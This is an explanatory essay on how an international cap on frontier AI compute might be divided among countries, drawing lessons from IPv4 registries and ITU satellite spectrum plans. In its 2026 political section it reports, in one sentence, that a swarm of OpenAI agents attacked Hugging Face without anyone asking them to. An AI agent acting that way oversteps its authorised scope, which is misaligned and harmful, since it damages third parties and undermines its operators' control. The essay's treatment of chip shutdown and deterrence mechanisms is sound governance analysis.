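# Allocating Frontier AI Compute Between Countries: Lessons from Internet Addresses and Radio Spectrum

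## How internet addresses and radio spectrum are allocated, and why compute is compared with them

Compute is the processing capacity that AI developers use to train and run their models. Several proposals would limit how much of it goes into the most capable models, known as frontier models. If such a limit applied to the world's total, someone would have to decide how much each country and each developer may use, and keep deciding as chips improve and new applicants appear. Who would decide, and could regional bodies do it, each for its own part of the world?

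Nobody allocates frontier AI compute between countries today, since no global limit on it exists. But international bodies have shared out two other scarce resources for decades. Five regional internet registries hand out the numerical addresses that networks need to exchange traffic. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains the treaty and the records under which countries use radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Both systems have had to handle applicants who ask for more than they need and latecomers who find the best shares gone. How far their experience applies to AI chips is a matter of inference.

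### Compute and its units

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data and on practice tasks. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer questions or do other tasks. One frontier training run can occupy a large data centre for months. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute, but a popular model produces so many answers that running it can use as much compute as training it.

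The same chips can train AI models and serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what an AI company might disclose about its compute, with 64% going to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to safety filters, other research and idle time. Little in the hardware ties a chip to one of these uses, so inspectors enforcing a limit on training alone would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

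Researchers measure a training run by the number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Because chips vary in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-centre model from 2022) that would have the same performance. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, so a cluster of 100,000 running for 90 days could in theory perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Real clusters perform far fewer because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, the total is about 3 × 10^26. Half as many chips could do the same run in 180 days, so a limit on chips mostly slows a developer's work. A limit on FLOP per training run instead caps the amount of computation that goes into one model.

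Some limits apply equally to everyone and do not have to be divided. One is a per-run ceiling, which forbids any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Another is the cap that Larsen and Dean propose on the proportion of each company's compute that goes to capabilities research, though it leaves the companies with the most chips as far ahead as before. An aggregate cap limits the total compute of all parties together, so it has to be divided among them. For a hypothetical example, if governments allowed 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide for frontier training, the cluster of 100,000 would use 1% of the cap. One party's share of the cap is a quota, and a quota that its holder can sell is a permit.

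### Why compute is a candidate for rationing

In 2018 Tim Hwang was among the first to point out that hardware mattered for governing AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They observe that AI development uses data, algorithms and compute, and that the first two are easy to share. Many people can use the same dataset, algorithm or trained model at once, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place.

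Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. (An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.) It is excludable, because a government or manufacturer can withhold chips far more easily than algorithms. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and calculate their performance. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating AI chip design, chip fabrication, and the making of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells those machines.

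Sastry and colleagues write that computational power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is fair for counting chips in a building open to inspection, but verifying what a rival power does with its chips is harder. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, but conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

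The concentration of chip supply may not last either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the American chips available to it because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. Still, foreign suppliers cannot withhold chips that a country makes for itself, and Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of their approach.

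They list others that bear directly on quotas. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed cap restrains them less each year. A small model with a dangerous skill in one narrow field could fall below any limit designed for large models. Whoever controls the distribution of compute gains a great deal of power. One safeguard they recommend is excluding small-scale computing, so a quota system would cover only a fairly small number of large users.

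Sastry and colleagues list allocation among the things that control of compute makes possible, meaning influence over which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. Their examples range from redistributing AI development across countries to changing its overall pace, and they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. They also suggest an international registry of AI chips, which is the most similar of their proposals to an internet registry. It would record who holds which chips, but deciding how many each party may hold is a further, more contentious step.

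They devote an appendix to uranium, a natural precedent for tracking a dangerous material and keeping it from the wrong hands. But an aggregate cap on compute would require dividing a fixed world total among rival claimants. No agency does this with uranium, and internet addresses and radio spectrum provide a longer record of that kind of allocation.

### How an address block reaches a customer

An internet address is a number that identifies where networks should deliver traffic, and the system works only if no two networks have the same number. IPv4, the older version of the system, uses addresses of 32 binary digits, which limits the supply to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The newer version, IPv6, has a practically unlimited supply, but much of the internet still depends on IPv4.

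Registries hand out IPv4 addresses in blocks of consecutive numbers. Engineers describe a block's size by the number of leading binary digits its addresses share, so a smaller number means a larger block. A /8 (read "slash eight") holds 16,777,216 addresses, a /22 holds 1,024 and a /24 holds 256.

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), now run by an affiliate of the non-profit organisation ICANN, is at the top of the chain. IANA used to keep a central pool of unused /8s. When a regional registry's stock fell below half a /8, or below what it expected to need over the next nine months, it could ask IANA for enough whole /8s to last about 18 months. In January 2010, IANA gave all the addresses that begin with 1 to APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. The other four registries are ARIN, mainly for the United States and Canada; RIPE NCC, for Europe, the Middle East and parts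 of Central Asia; LACNIC, for Latin America and part of the Caribbean; and AFRINIC, for Africa.

Suppose an internet provider in Fiji is signing up its first customers. It joined APNIC and applied for addresses when the registry still had plenty. APNIC's staff checked the request against rules that network operators and others in the region had agreed on. The main rule was a needs test, which requires applicants to show that they will use the addresses they ask for. The staff then gave the provider a /22, a block of 1,024 addresses, and recorded the block under the provider's name in a public database. The provider announced the block to neighbouring networks, which passed the announcement on until routers around the world could direct traffic to it. It lends each household one address while the household is connected, and gives eight consecutive addresses to a hotel that runs its own servers.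 APNIC has no dealings with the households or the hotel.

Governments play little part in this process. Fiji has no national share, and the provider deals with APNIC directly. In some countries, including Japan and China, a national registry sits between the provider and APNIC. APNIC's authority depends on contracts with its members and on other network operators' willingness to trust its records, because it cannot itself stop anyone from using a number.

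On 3 February 2011 IANA gave out its last five /8 blocks of IPv4 addresses, one to each regional registry, although the regions differed greatly in population and demand. Most of the registries have since used up their free pools, and a newcomer who wants more than a small block usually has to buy or lease addresses from an existing holder. Many of the largest holdings are legacy addresses, which American universities, companies and government departments received before the regional registries existed.

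### How a satellite gets its frequencies

Radio frequencies do not run out in that way, because a transmission occupies a frequency only while it lasts and only as far as it carries. Stations in Peru and Poland can often use the same one. Frequencies are scarce because two strong signals on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Satellites make the problem international, because one satellite can cover a third of the globe.

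The ITU's 194 member states deal with this through a treaty, the Radio Regulations, which includes a table reserving each band of frequencies for particular services, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellite links. The table has a column for each of three regions, and the same band may be reserved for different services in different regions. Region 1 covers Europe, Africa, the former Soviet Union, Mongolia and much of the Middle East. Region 2 covers the Americas and Greenland, and Region 3 covers the rest of Asia and most of Oceania. For example, radio amateurs in the Americas have the frequencies from 7.2 to 7.3 megahertz, which are reserved for broadcasters in the other two regions. Each government licenses its own users within the limits set by the table.

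A satellite needs a national licence, and a government must also file the plans for it with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Suppose a Brazilian company wants to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. The company cannot apply to the ITU itself, so it goes to the Brazilian regulator, which notifies the ITU that Brazil plans to use certain frequencies at a certain position in orbit. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks this filing against the Radio Regulations and publishes it in a fortnightly circular. Other governments then have four months to object that the new satellite might interfere with theirs.

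Brazil then coordinates with each objecting government, negotiating over signal strength, coverage and position. Priority depends on when the Bureau received each filing, and later filers have to work around earlier ones. Brazil has seven years from the date the Bureau received its filing to get a satellite working at the position. If it succeeds, it notifies the Bureau, which examines the case and enters the frequencies in the Master Register. Registration gives Brazil's use of the frequencies a right to protection, so later operators must avoid interfering with it.

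Such a system rewards speed, and countries without a space industry complained that the best positions would be gone before they were ready. The members responded by setting aside planned bands, in which every country has a reserved share whether or not it can use it yet. The ITU thus runs both a queue and a set of national entitlements. The members meet about every four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference to change the rules, and they can revise the treaty itself. The last conference was in Dubai at the end of 2023, and the next is due in 2027.

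Each internet region has a registry with staff, members, a budget and a stock of addresses to give out, whereas an ITU region is only a column in the table of frequency allocations. Governments in Europe, Africa and elsewhere form groups to prepare common positions before ITU conferences, but no regional office decides which satellite gets which frequency. The internet registries are therefore a working model for regional compute bodies, while the ITU is an example of governments managing a scarce resource worldwide without regional bodies.

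### Where the comparison is close and where it strains

An aggregate cap on compute would have much in common with both regimes. Users in many countries would compete for a limited total, no single government would have an accepted right to divide it, and early holders would start with a large advantage. Somebody would also have to keep a record of who held what, and rivals would have to trust it.

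Compute differs greatly from both, though. IPv4 addresses are scarce because their format allows only a fixed number of them, and usable frequencies are scarce because of physics. Compute under a cap would be scarce because governments had agreed to limit it. Factories would go on making chips, and the parties could raise or abandon the cap whenever it became inconvenient.

A second difference is that an address block is ready to use, whereas a compute quota would be only a permission. The quota's holder would still have to buy chips from suppliers in countries that might refuse to sell. A satellite filing is a closer parallel, because it is of little use to a country that can neither build nor buy a satellite.

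The most important difference between compute and these resources is probably the incentive to follow the rules. Two networks that announce the same addresses disrupt each other's traffic, and a satellite operator who ignores coordination risks interference with its own signal. Most participants want the records to be accurate because they suffer when the records are wrong. A developer that exceeded its compute quota would get a better model without disturbing anyone else's training run, and any harm would come much later and fall on everybody. So even where the address system is orderly, it is weak evidence that developers would keep to compute quotas without outside enforcement.

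Regional compute bodies would also have very unequal numbers of applicants. Thousands of network operators apply to each internet registry, but most of the companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese. A North American compute body would deal mainly with a few very large companies based in one country, and an African one might have no applicants for years.

### The political position in late 2026

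Pressure for restraint grew during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days with ideas for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, reasoning that it may be easier to start in the US and include other countries later.

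In September Amodei (2026), the head of an AI laboratory, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. The plan would limit the rate of progress but would not set a world total of compute to divide.

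Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals. Donald Trump rejected them within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Chinese state media described a slowdown as an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive and thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

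Washington and Beijing did agree on smaller steps when Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not mention compute. Days later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). By 2 October, Trump was again dismissing joint safety work with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

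The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most specific substantive commitment on AI the two governments have made this year, but it covers how the technology is used, not its scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

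The United States already decides on its own how much American compute reaches China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, AsiaOne reported, and Bessent defended that limit on CNBC as a firm line. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including access to chips rented in data centres abroad. Even the advocates of pacing want to keep these controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

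That policy is hard to reconcile with an aggregate cap, because China would want a quota it could fill and American policy is to keep it from filling one. The internet registries never had to settle such a dispute, because they developed among engineers before most governments took an interest in addresses. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

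## Choosing what to count and setting the limit

Governments that wanted to hold back frontier AI would need to agree on what to count before they could negotiate shares. They could limit the FLOP in a single training run, the chips a party holds, the training FLOP it uses in a year, or the proportion of its compute it uses to make models more capable. The choice affects how easily developers could get round the limit and whether there would be a total to divide between countries.

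### Four quantities to limit

Regulators increasingly set thresholds on the total FLOP of a single training run to identify models that might cause concern (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A developer can calculate this total before the run begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

A model's training compute is harder to measure when another model helps to train it. A developer might spend 10^27 FLOP on a large model, have it write training material for a small one (a technique called distillation), and report only the small model's FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, proposes counting every computation that could have changed the model's output. The small model's total would then include the large model's training, the preparation of the data and any later fine-tuning. Discarded trial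 models would not count, so developers could run many experiments without adding to the total. Developers could also split one big run into many small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of per-chip caps, since each piece could stay under the cap.

Limiting the number of chips a party owns avoids the question of which computation belongs to a training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, which would let a party own five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. Inspectors could check such a cap without looking at anyone's code. But a party could accumulate computation by running its few chips for years. Two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents may also train models at different speeds,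 because a cluster's practical capacity depends partly on how quickly its chips read from memory and exchange data (Al Ramiah et al.).

Barnett also describes a cap on the operations a party may use in a given period, for instance 10^21 FLOP a month, with a fresh budget each month or after an audit. Splitting a run into pieces doesn't get around this cap, because the pieces count toward the same total. The cap is difficult to meter, because somebody has to count operations across all of a party's machines, either through the cloud companies that rent out chips or through counters on the chips themselves. Spending is a cruder measure, but companies already track it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested using a developer's annual spending on AI research or compute to decide whether frontier regulation applies to it.

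Larsen and Dean would let a company use at most 15% of its own compute for work that makes models more capable. They count any workload with that effect, even if it also improves safety, and admit that many cases are borderline. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI systems speed up AI research) by a year. They expect a year to be too little on its own and would use it to set up something more durable. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubles its chips also doubles the compute it may use for that work.

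### When there is a total to divide

Governments could apply any of these limits to each party separately, as in Barnett's examples. If every developer may hold up to 100,000 H100s, a newcomer doesn't reduce anyone else's limit, and nobody has to weigh Brazil's claim against Japan's. But the world total grows with the number of developers, and a company at its limit has a reason to set up a second company. An aggregate cap fixes the total, so extra chips for one developer mean fewer for the rest, and someone has to decide how to divide them.

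The hypothetical cap on frontier training is 10 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If the average chip in that count performed like an H100, the cap would allow about half of them to be used for frontier training. That is enough for 100 clusters of 100,000 chips, and a developer who wanted another would have to wait until someone gave one up.

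The cap can also be converted into FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one of these clusters delivers about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and about 1.3 × 10^27 in a full year. The 100 clusters together deliver about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP a year.

The 40% matters as much as the number of chips. If engineers raised it to 60%, the same 10 million chips would deliver 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP a year, so a cap on chips would allow 50% more computation without anyone breaking it. A yearly cap on FLOP would prevent this, but someone would have to monitor what every cluster was doing.

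### The limits in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify thresholds. These are the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft. The last column below adds how long a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take to reach each ban's threshold at 40% utilisation.

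| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licensing or monitoring above | Limit on processing speed | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | 290 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 290 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s | none | 7 hours |

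The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is firmer than their own wording. They describe 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it brings closer scrutiny. They may still have meant a ban, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. Aguirre's speed limit restricts how fast a finished model may run, whatever the size of the data centre, and would stop a very capable system from working at many times human speed.

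The two limits differ by a factor of a thousand because the bans have different aims. Scher and colleagues want AI capabilities to stop advancing. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so they set theirs low enough to cover models already released, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep running those models but could not train new ones of that size. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP was higher than any training run when he proposed it in March 2025, so it left room for growth, and training runs have since been growing toward it. The research group Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

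None of these thresholds limits the world's total compute. Under the lowest ban, every cluster of 100,000 H100s could still finish more than 1,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. To limit the total, an authority would also have to set an aggregate cap, and none of the four proposals gives a figure for one.

### Natural and chosen scarcity

IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and no committee can vote to add more. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, recalls in ARIN's *Internet Evolution* that engineers assumed they would never run out, because there were only a few hundred thousand large computers at the time. DECnet, a rival system, had 16-bit addresses and room for about 65,000 machines, and within ten years of its heyday personal computers had made that limit a problem.

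Spectrum has a less rigid limit. Physics determines how far a signal of a given strength travels and how much information a band can carry through a given level of noise. But the number of users who can share a band also depends on the quality of their transmitters and receivers, so the same band can serve more users as radios improve.

Compute has no natural ceiling near its present scale, and the supply is growing fast. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days, although data centres of that kind typically take one to two years.

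A network operator that thinks its share of IPv4 addresses is too small can only ask for part of what others hold. Governments could change a compute cap, so a country unhappy with its quota could press for a higher cap without taking chips from any other country. That might make the first division easier to negotiate, since every party could hope for more later. It would probably also make the cap less stable, because the parties with the smallest quotas would always have a reason to raise it.

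### Substitutes and revision

When addresses ran short, engineers found ways to need fewer of them. Network address translation lets many devices share one public address, as the phones and laptops in a home usually do, but it adds equipment and complexity, and its cost rises as the network grows. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, enough to end the shortage, but it is not compatible with IPv4. Operators had to pay for a new system that did much the same as the old one, and many put it off. Huston says that India moved a billion users to IPv6 within 12 months, starting in 2017, while China has gone more slowly. He thinks that addresses still matter but may not always, since users find services by name and a device that only fetches content can change its address at will. An IPv4 block is therefore worth roughly what it would cost its holder to do without it.

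Digital television similarly fits several programmes into the frequencies that one analogue channel occupied, and governments moved some of the freed spectrum to mobile phones. Mobile operators reuse the same frequencies across a city by dividing it into small cells.

Everybody gained from these substitutes, because nobody had wanted the shortage. A compute cap would create a shortage on purpose, and each improvement in algorithms would undo some of it. Epoch AI measures such improvements as a "compute-equivalent gain", where a gain of two means that developers get the same result with half the compute. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. Barnett cites an estimate that, overall, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

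At that rate, the hypothetical cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would after two years allow as much as 90 million would have allowed at the start. To keep the cap's original effect, the authority would have to cut it to about 1.1 million, and a developer with 1% of the cap would go from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 11,000. No internet registry has had to shrink all its members' holdings on a schedule. Improvements in chips are easier to handle, because a faster chip counts as more H100-equivalents. A fixed limit on processing speed would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improved, and eventually perhaps to single chips.

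Algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the main training stage of two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Even a cap of eight H100s per party would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and the unpublished work of closed laboratories, so the discoveries took more compute than he estimated. The compute behind new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have slowed past research only a little might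 slow it more by 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, expects a larger effect. In a follow-up, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion go about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate comes from a model whose inputs are partly guesses, and Larsen says that most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now. Barnett asked which past ideas researchers could have found with few chips, whereas Larsen's estimate is for a period in which AI systems do much of the research, so having fewer chips would also mean having fewer researchers.

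Either way, an authority would have to keep revising its limit. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve or raise it if that proved safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts that could lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP thresholds without going back to the full Parliament.

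Delegating the decision is harder when the limit is an aggregate cap, because lowering a cap takes chips away from particular countries, while lowering a per-run ceiling changes one rule for everyone. Quotas set as percentages of the cap would at least shrink automatically, without a new negotiation over how much each country loses.

### Chips that pile up behind a limit

A regime could restrict what people do with chips but leave them free to build more. In the Plan A scenario, for example, the United States and China agree to pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that this is like stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

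His argument uses the plan's own numbers. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have without the build-up, so a year of progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and a year of progress would take less than a day. A government that suspected its rival of preparing to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first.

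The same objection applies to per-run ceilings, a 15% cap on capabilities work, and a cap that covers only the chips in frontier training, since a company could switch the rest of its chips to forbidden work very quickly.

Plan A relies on deterrence. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other, and a side that caught the other cheating would stop the messages and destroy the cheat's data centres. Davidson doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, by which time the cheat could have finished or copied its models elsewhere. Destruction might also come too late if the cheat had disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard the sites. He worries most that the injured side would not punish a violation, because its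 own data centres would be destroyed in return. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from striking each other would, under Plan A, discourage enforcement.

He would rather limit hardware by banning new compute and new chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of algorithms, and says this would be easier to enforce. He also lists "GPU arms control" as a plan worth working out in detail. Under this plan, countries would limit their stock of AI chips or how fast they add to it.

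Limiting hardware also has drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in a form people cannot follow, and a shortage of chips favours small models. Secret projects can also get hold of better software more easily than chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he would start with the limit on hardware because governments could relax it later. Imposing the limit later would mean destroying data centres that people had come to depend on.

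To meet his objection, a cap would have to cover every advanced AI chip, including those that only serve customers. In the hypothetical case, that means all 20 million or so, not just the 10 million used for frontier training. Many more companies and countries would then need a quota, including some that have never trained a frontier model and do not intend to.

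## Dividing the limit among countries

A cap on all advanced chips would affect nearly every country, though most have hardly any. Governments could let users claim parts of the total until none remained, which is how engineers gave out the first internet addresses and how the ITU still handles most satellite claims. They could also reserve a share for each country in advance, as the ITU does in its planned bands. Countries have used both methods for decades and have complained about both.

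### How North America got most of the addresses

When IPv4 became a standard in 1981, Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, handled requests for addresses personally. Blocks came in only three sizes, with 256, 65,536 or 16.8 million addresses, so an organisation that needed more than 65,536 might receive 16.8 million. *A Primer on IPv4 Scarcity* (Richter, Allman and colleagues, 2014) counts 43 of the largest blocks registered in 1981. Those blocks held more than 700 million addresses, far more than the number of machines then connected.

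Most of the recipients were American, because the internet began as an American research network. MIT, Ford and Apple each ended up with 16.8 million addresses, and the US Department of Defense with about a dozen blocks of that size. The addresses cost nothing, and few people expected them to run out. (Some holders later sold theirs for a great deal of money.)

During the 1990s engineers introduced blocks of intermediate sizes, and the new regional registries began to apply the needs test, which also required applicants to show that they had used most of their earlier addresses. The table shows addresses per person in February 2015, based on registry totals from Richter and colleagues and rounded UN population figures for that year.

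| Registry and region | Addresses given out | Of which legacy | Addresses per person | Final /8 block, addresses per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN (mainly US and Canada) | 1,686 million | 1,089 million | 4.7 | 47 |
| RIPE NCC (Europe, Middle East, parts of Central Asia) | 799 million | 200 million | 0.7 | 15 |
| LACNIC (Latin America) | 183 million | 10 million | 0.3 | 27 |
| APNIC (Asia and the Pacific) | 856 million | 74 million | 0.2 | 4 |
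| AFRINIC (Africa) | 75 million | under 1 million | 0.06 | 14 |

North America had about 75 times as many addresses per person as Africa. Even without legacy blocks, it would have had about 1.7 addresses per person, more than 25 times the African figure. A provider needed customers and equipment to pass the needs test, so addresses went where there was already money to build networks. A needs test for compute would probably have the same effect, since a start-up in Nairobi could not show that it needed 100,000 chips unless it could pay for them.

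The needs test reduced waste. By February 2015, network operators were announcing more than 90% of the addresses that registries had given out under the test, but only about half of the legacy addresses.

On 3 February 2011, IANA split its last five /8 blocks equally among the five regional registries, under another rule that the regional communities had agreed on and ICANN had ratified in 2009. North America received about 11 times as many addresses per person from this split as Asia and the Pacific. APNIC, whose region had the most people and the fastest growth, had to start on its final block in April 2011. RIPE NCC reached that point in September 2012 and LACNIC in June 2014, while AFRINIC still had several years' supply.

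The registries probably accepted equal division because the five blocks made up only about 2% of the address space and the shortage had not yet arrived. Nobody proposed taking back the hundreds of millions of addresses that American organisations already held and dividing those equally too. Equal division also spared the registries an argument over population figures or forecasts of demand. Each registry then limited members to one small allocation from its last block, which kept some addresses for newcomers.

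### The Bogotá Declaration and the satellite plans

Geostationary satellites that use the same frequencies usually have to be two or three degrees apart, so the orbit has room for only a limited number. In the 1960s and 1970s, orbital positions went to whoever filed first, which in practice meant the few countries that could launch satellites.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed the stretches of the geostationary orbit above their territory. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate outer space but does not define where space begins. The equatorial states argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it, and that anyone who wanted to put a satellite there would need their permission. They left the stretches above the high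 seas to humanity as a whole, and called the ITU's approach unfair to countries without the technology or money to use the orbit.

The countries with satellites rejected the claim, and the equatorial states, which had no means of removing a satellite, eventually stopped pressing the claim. But developing countries had more success changing the ITU's rules, because each member has one vote and they had become the majority.

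The ITU convention of 1973 promised countries equitable access to frequencies and the geostationary orbit "according to their needs and the technical facilities at their disposal". A country without rockets or satellites could expect little from that. In 1982 the members replaced the phrase with a reference to the special needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries, a concession to the states on the equator. Article 44 of the ITU's present constitution has nearly the same wording. It does not define equitable access and requires members only to bear the principle in mind.

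The planned bands gave countries more definite shares. A 1977 conference drew up a plan for satellites that broadcast television directly to homes in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. Each country received a position in orbit, a handful of channels and a beam shaped to cover its territory. The Americas adopted their own plan in 1983. The United States had opposed such plans, arguing that they would lock in existing technology and leave good positions empty while countries that could use them waited. Developing countries still won a second plan, at conferences in 1985 and 1988, that reserved at least one position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth for every member to use for a national communications satellite. Most of the commercially useful satellite bands stayed outside the plans.

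The United States had predicted that the plan would freeze technology, and it was largely right. The 1977 plan was designed around powerful satellites because home receivers were then poor. Receivers improved, and by 1989 the Luxembourg company SES was broadcasting to small dishes from Astra, a cheaper, less powerful satellite that used frequencies outside the plan. In Britain, Sky rented channels on Astra and started quickly, while its rival BSB built satellites for Britain's reserved position. The two companies merged in 1990 and kept Astra. Most poorer countries never launched anything into their reserved positions. A conference in 2000 redesigned much of the plan for digital television and gave countries more channels, but few countries used those either.

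Some reserved shares also lost value while they were unused. Operators may add satellites to the planned bands if the countries affected agree, and the broadcasting plan's rules treat a government that does not answer in time as having agreed. Ministries with few radio engineers missed notices, and over the years interference from the added satellites made some national shares nearly useless. In 2019 the members gave the worst-affected countries priority in claiming new positions, and dozens of them applied, many in Africa.

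Even so, the reservations have helped the countries that hold them. A country that is ready to launch 30 years late still has a place, whereas a latecomer to internet addresses has to buy them. The burden on other users was small because the plans covered only part of the spectrum.

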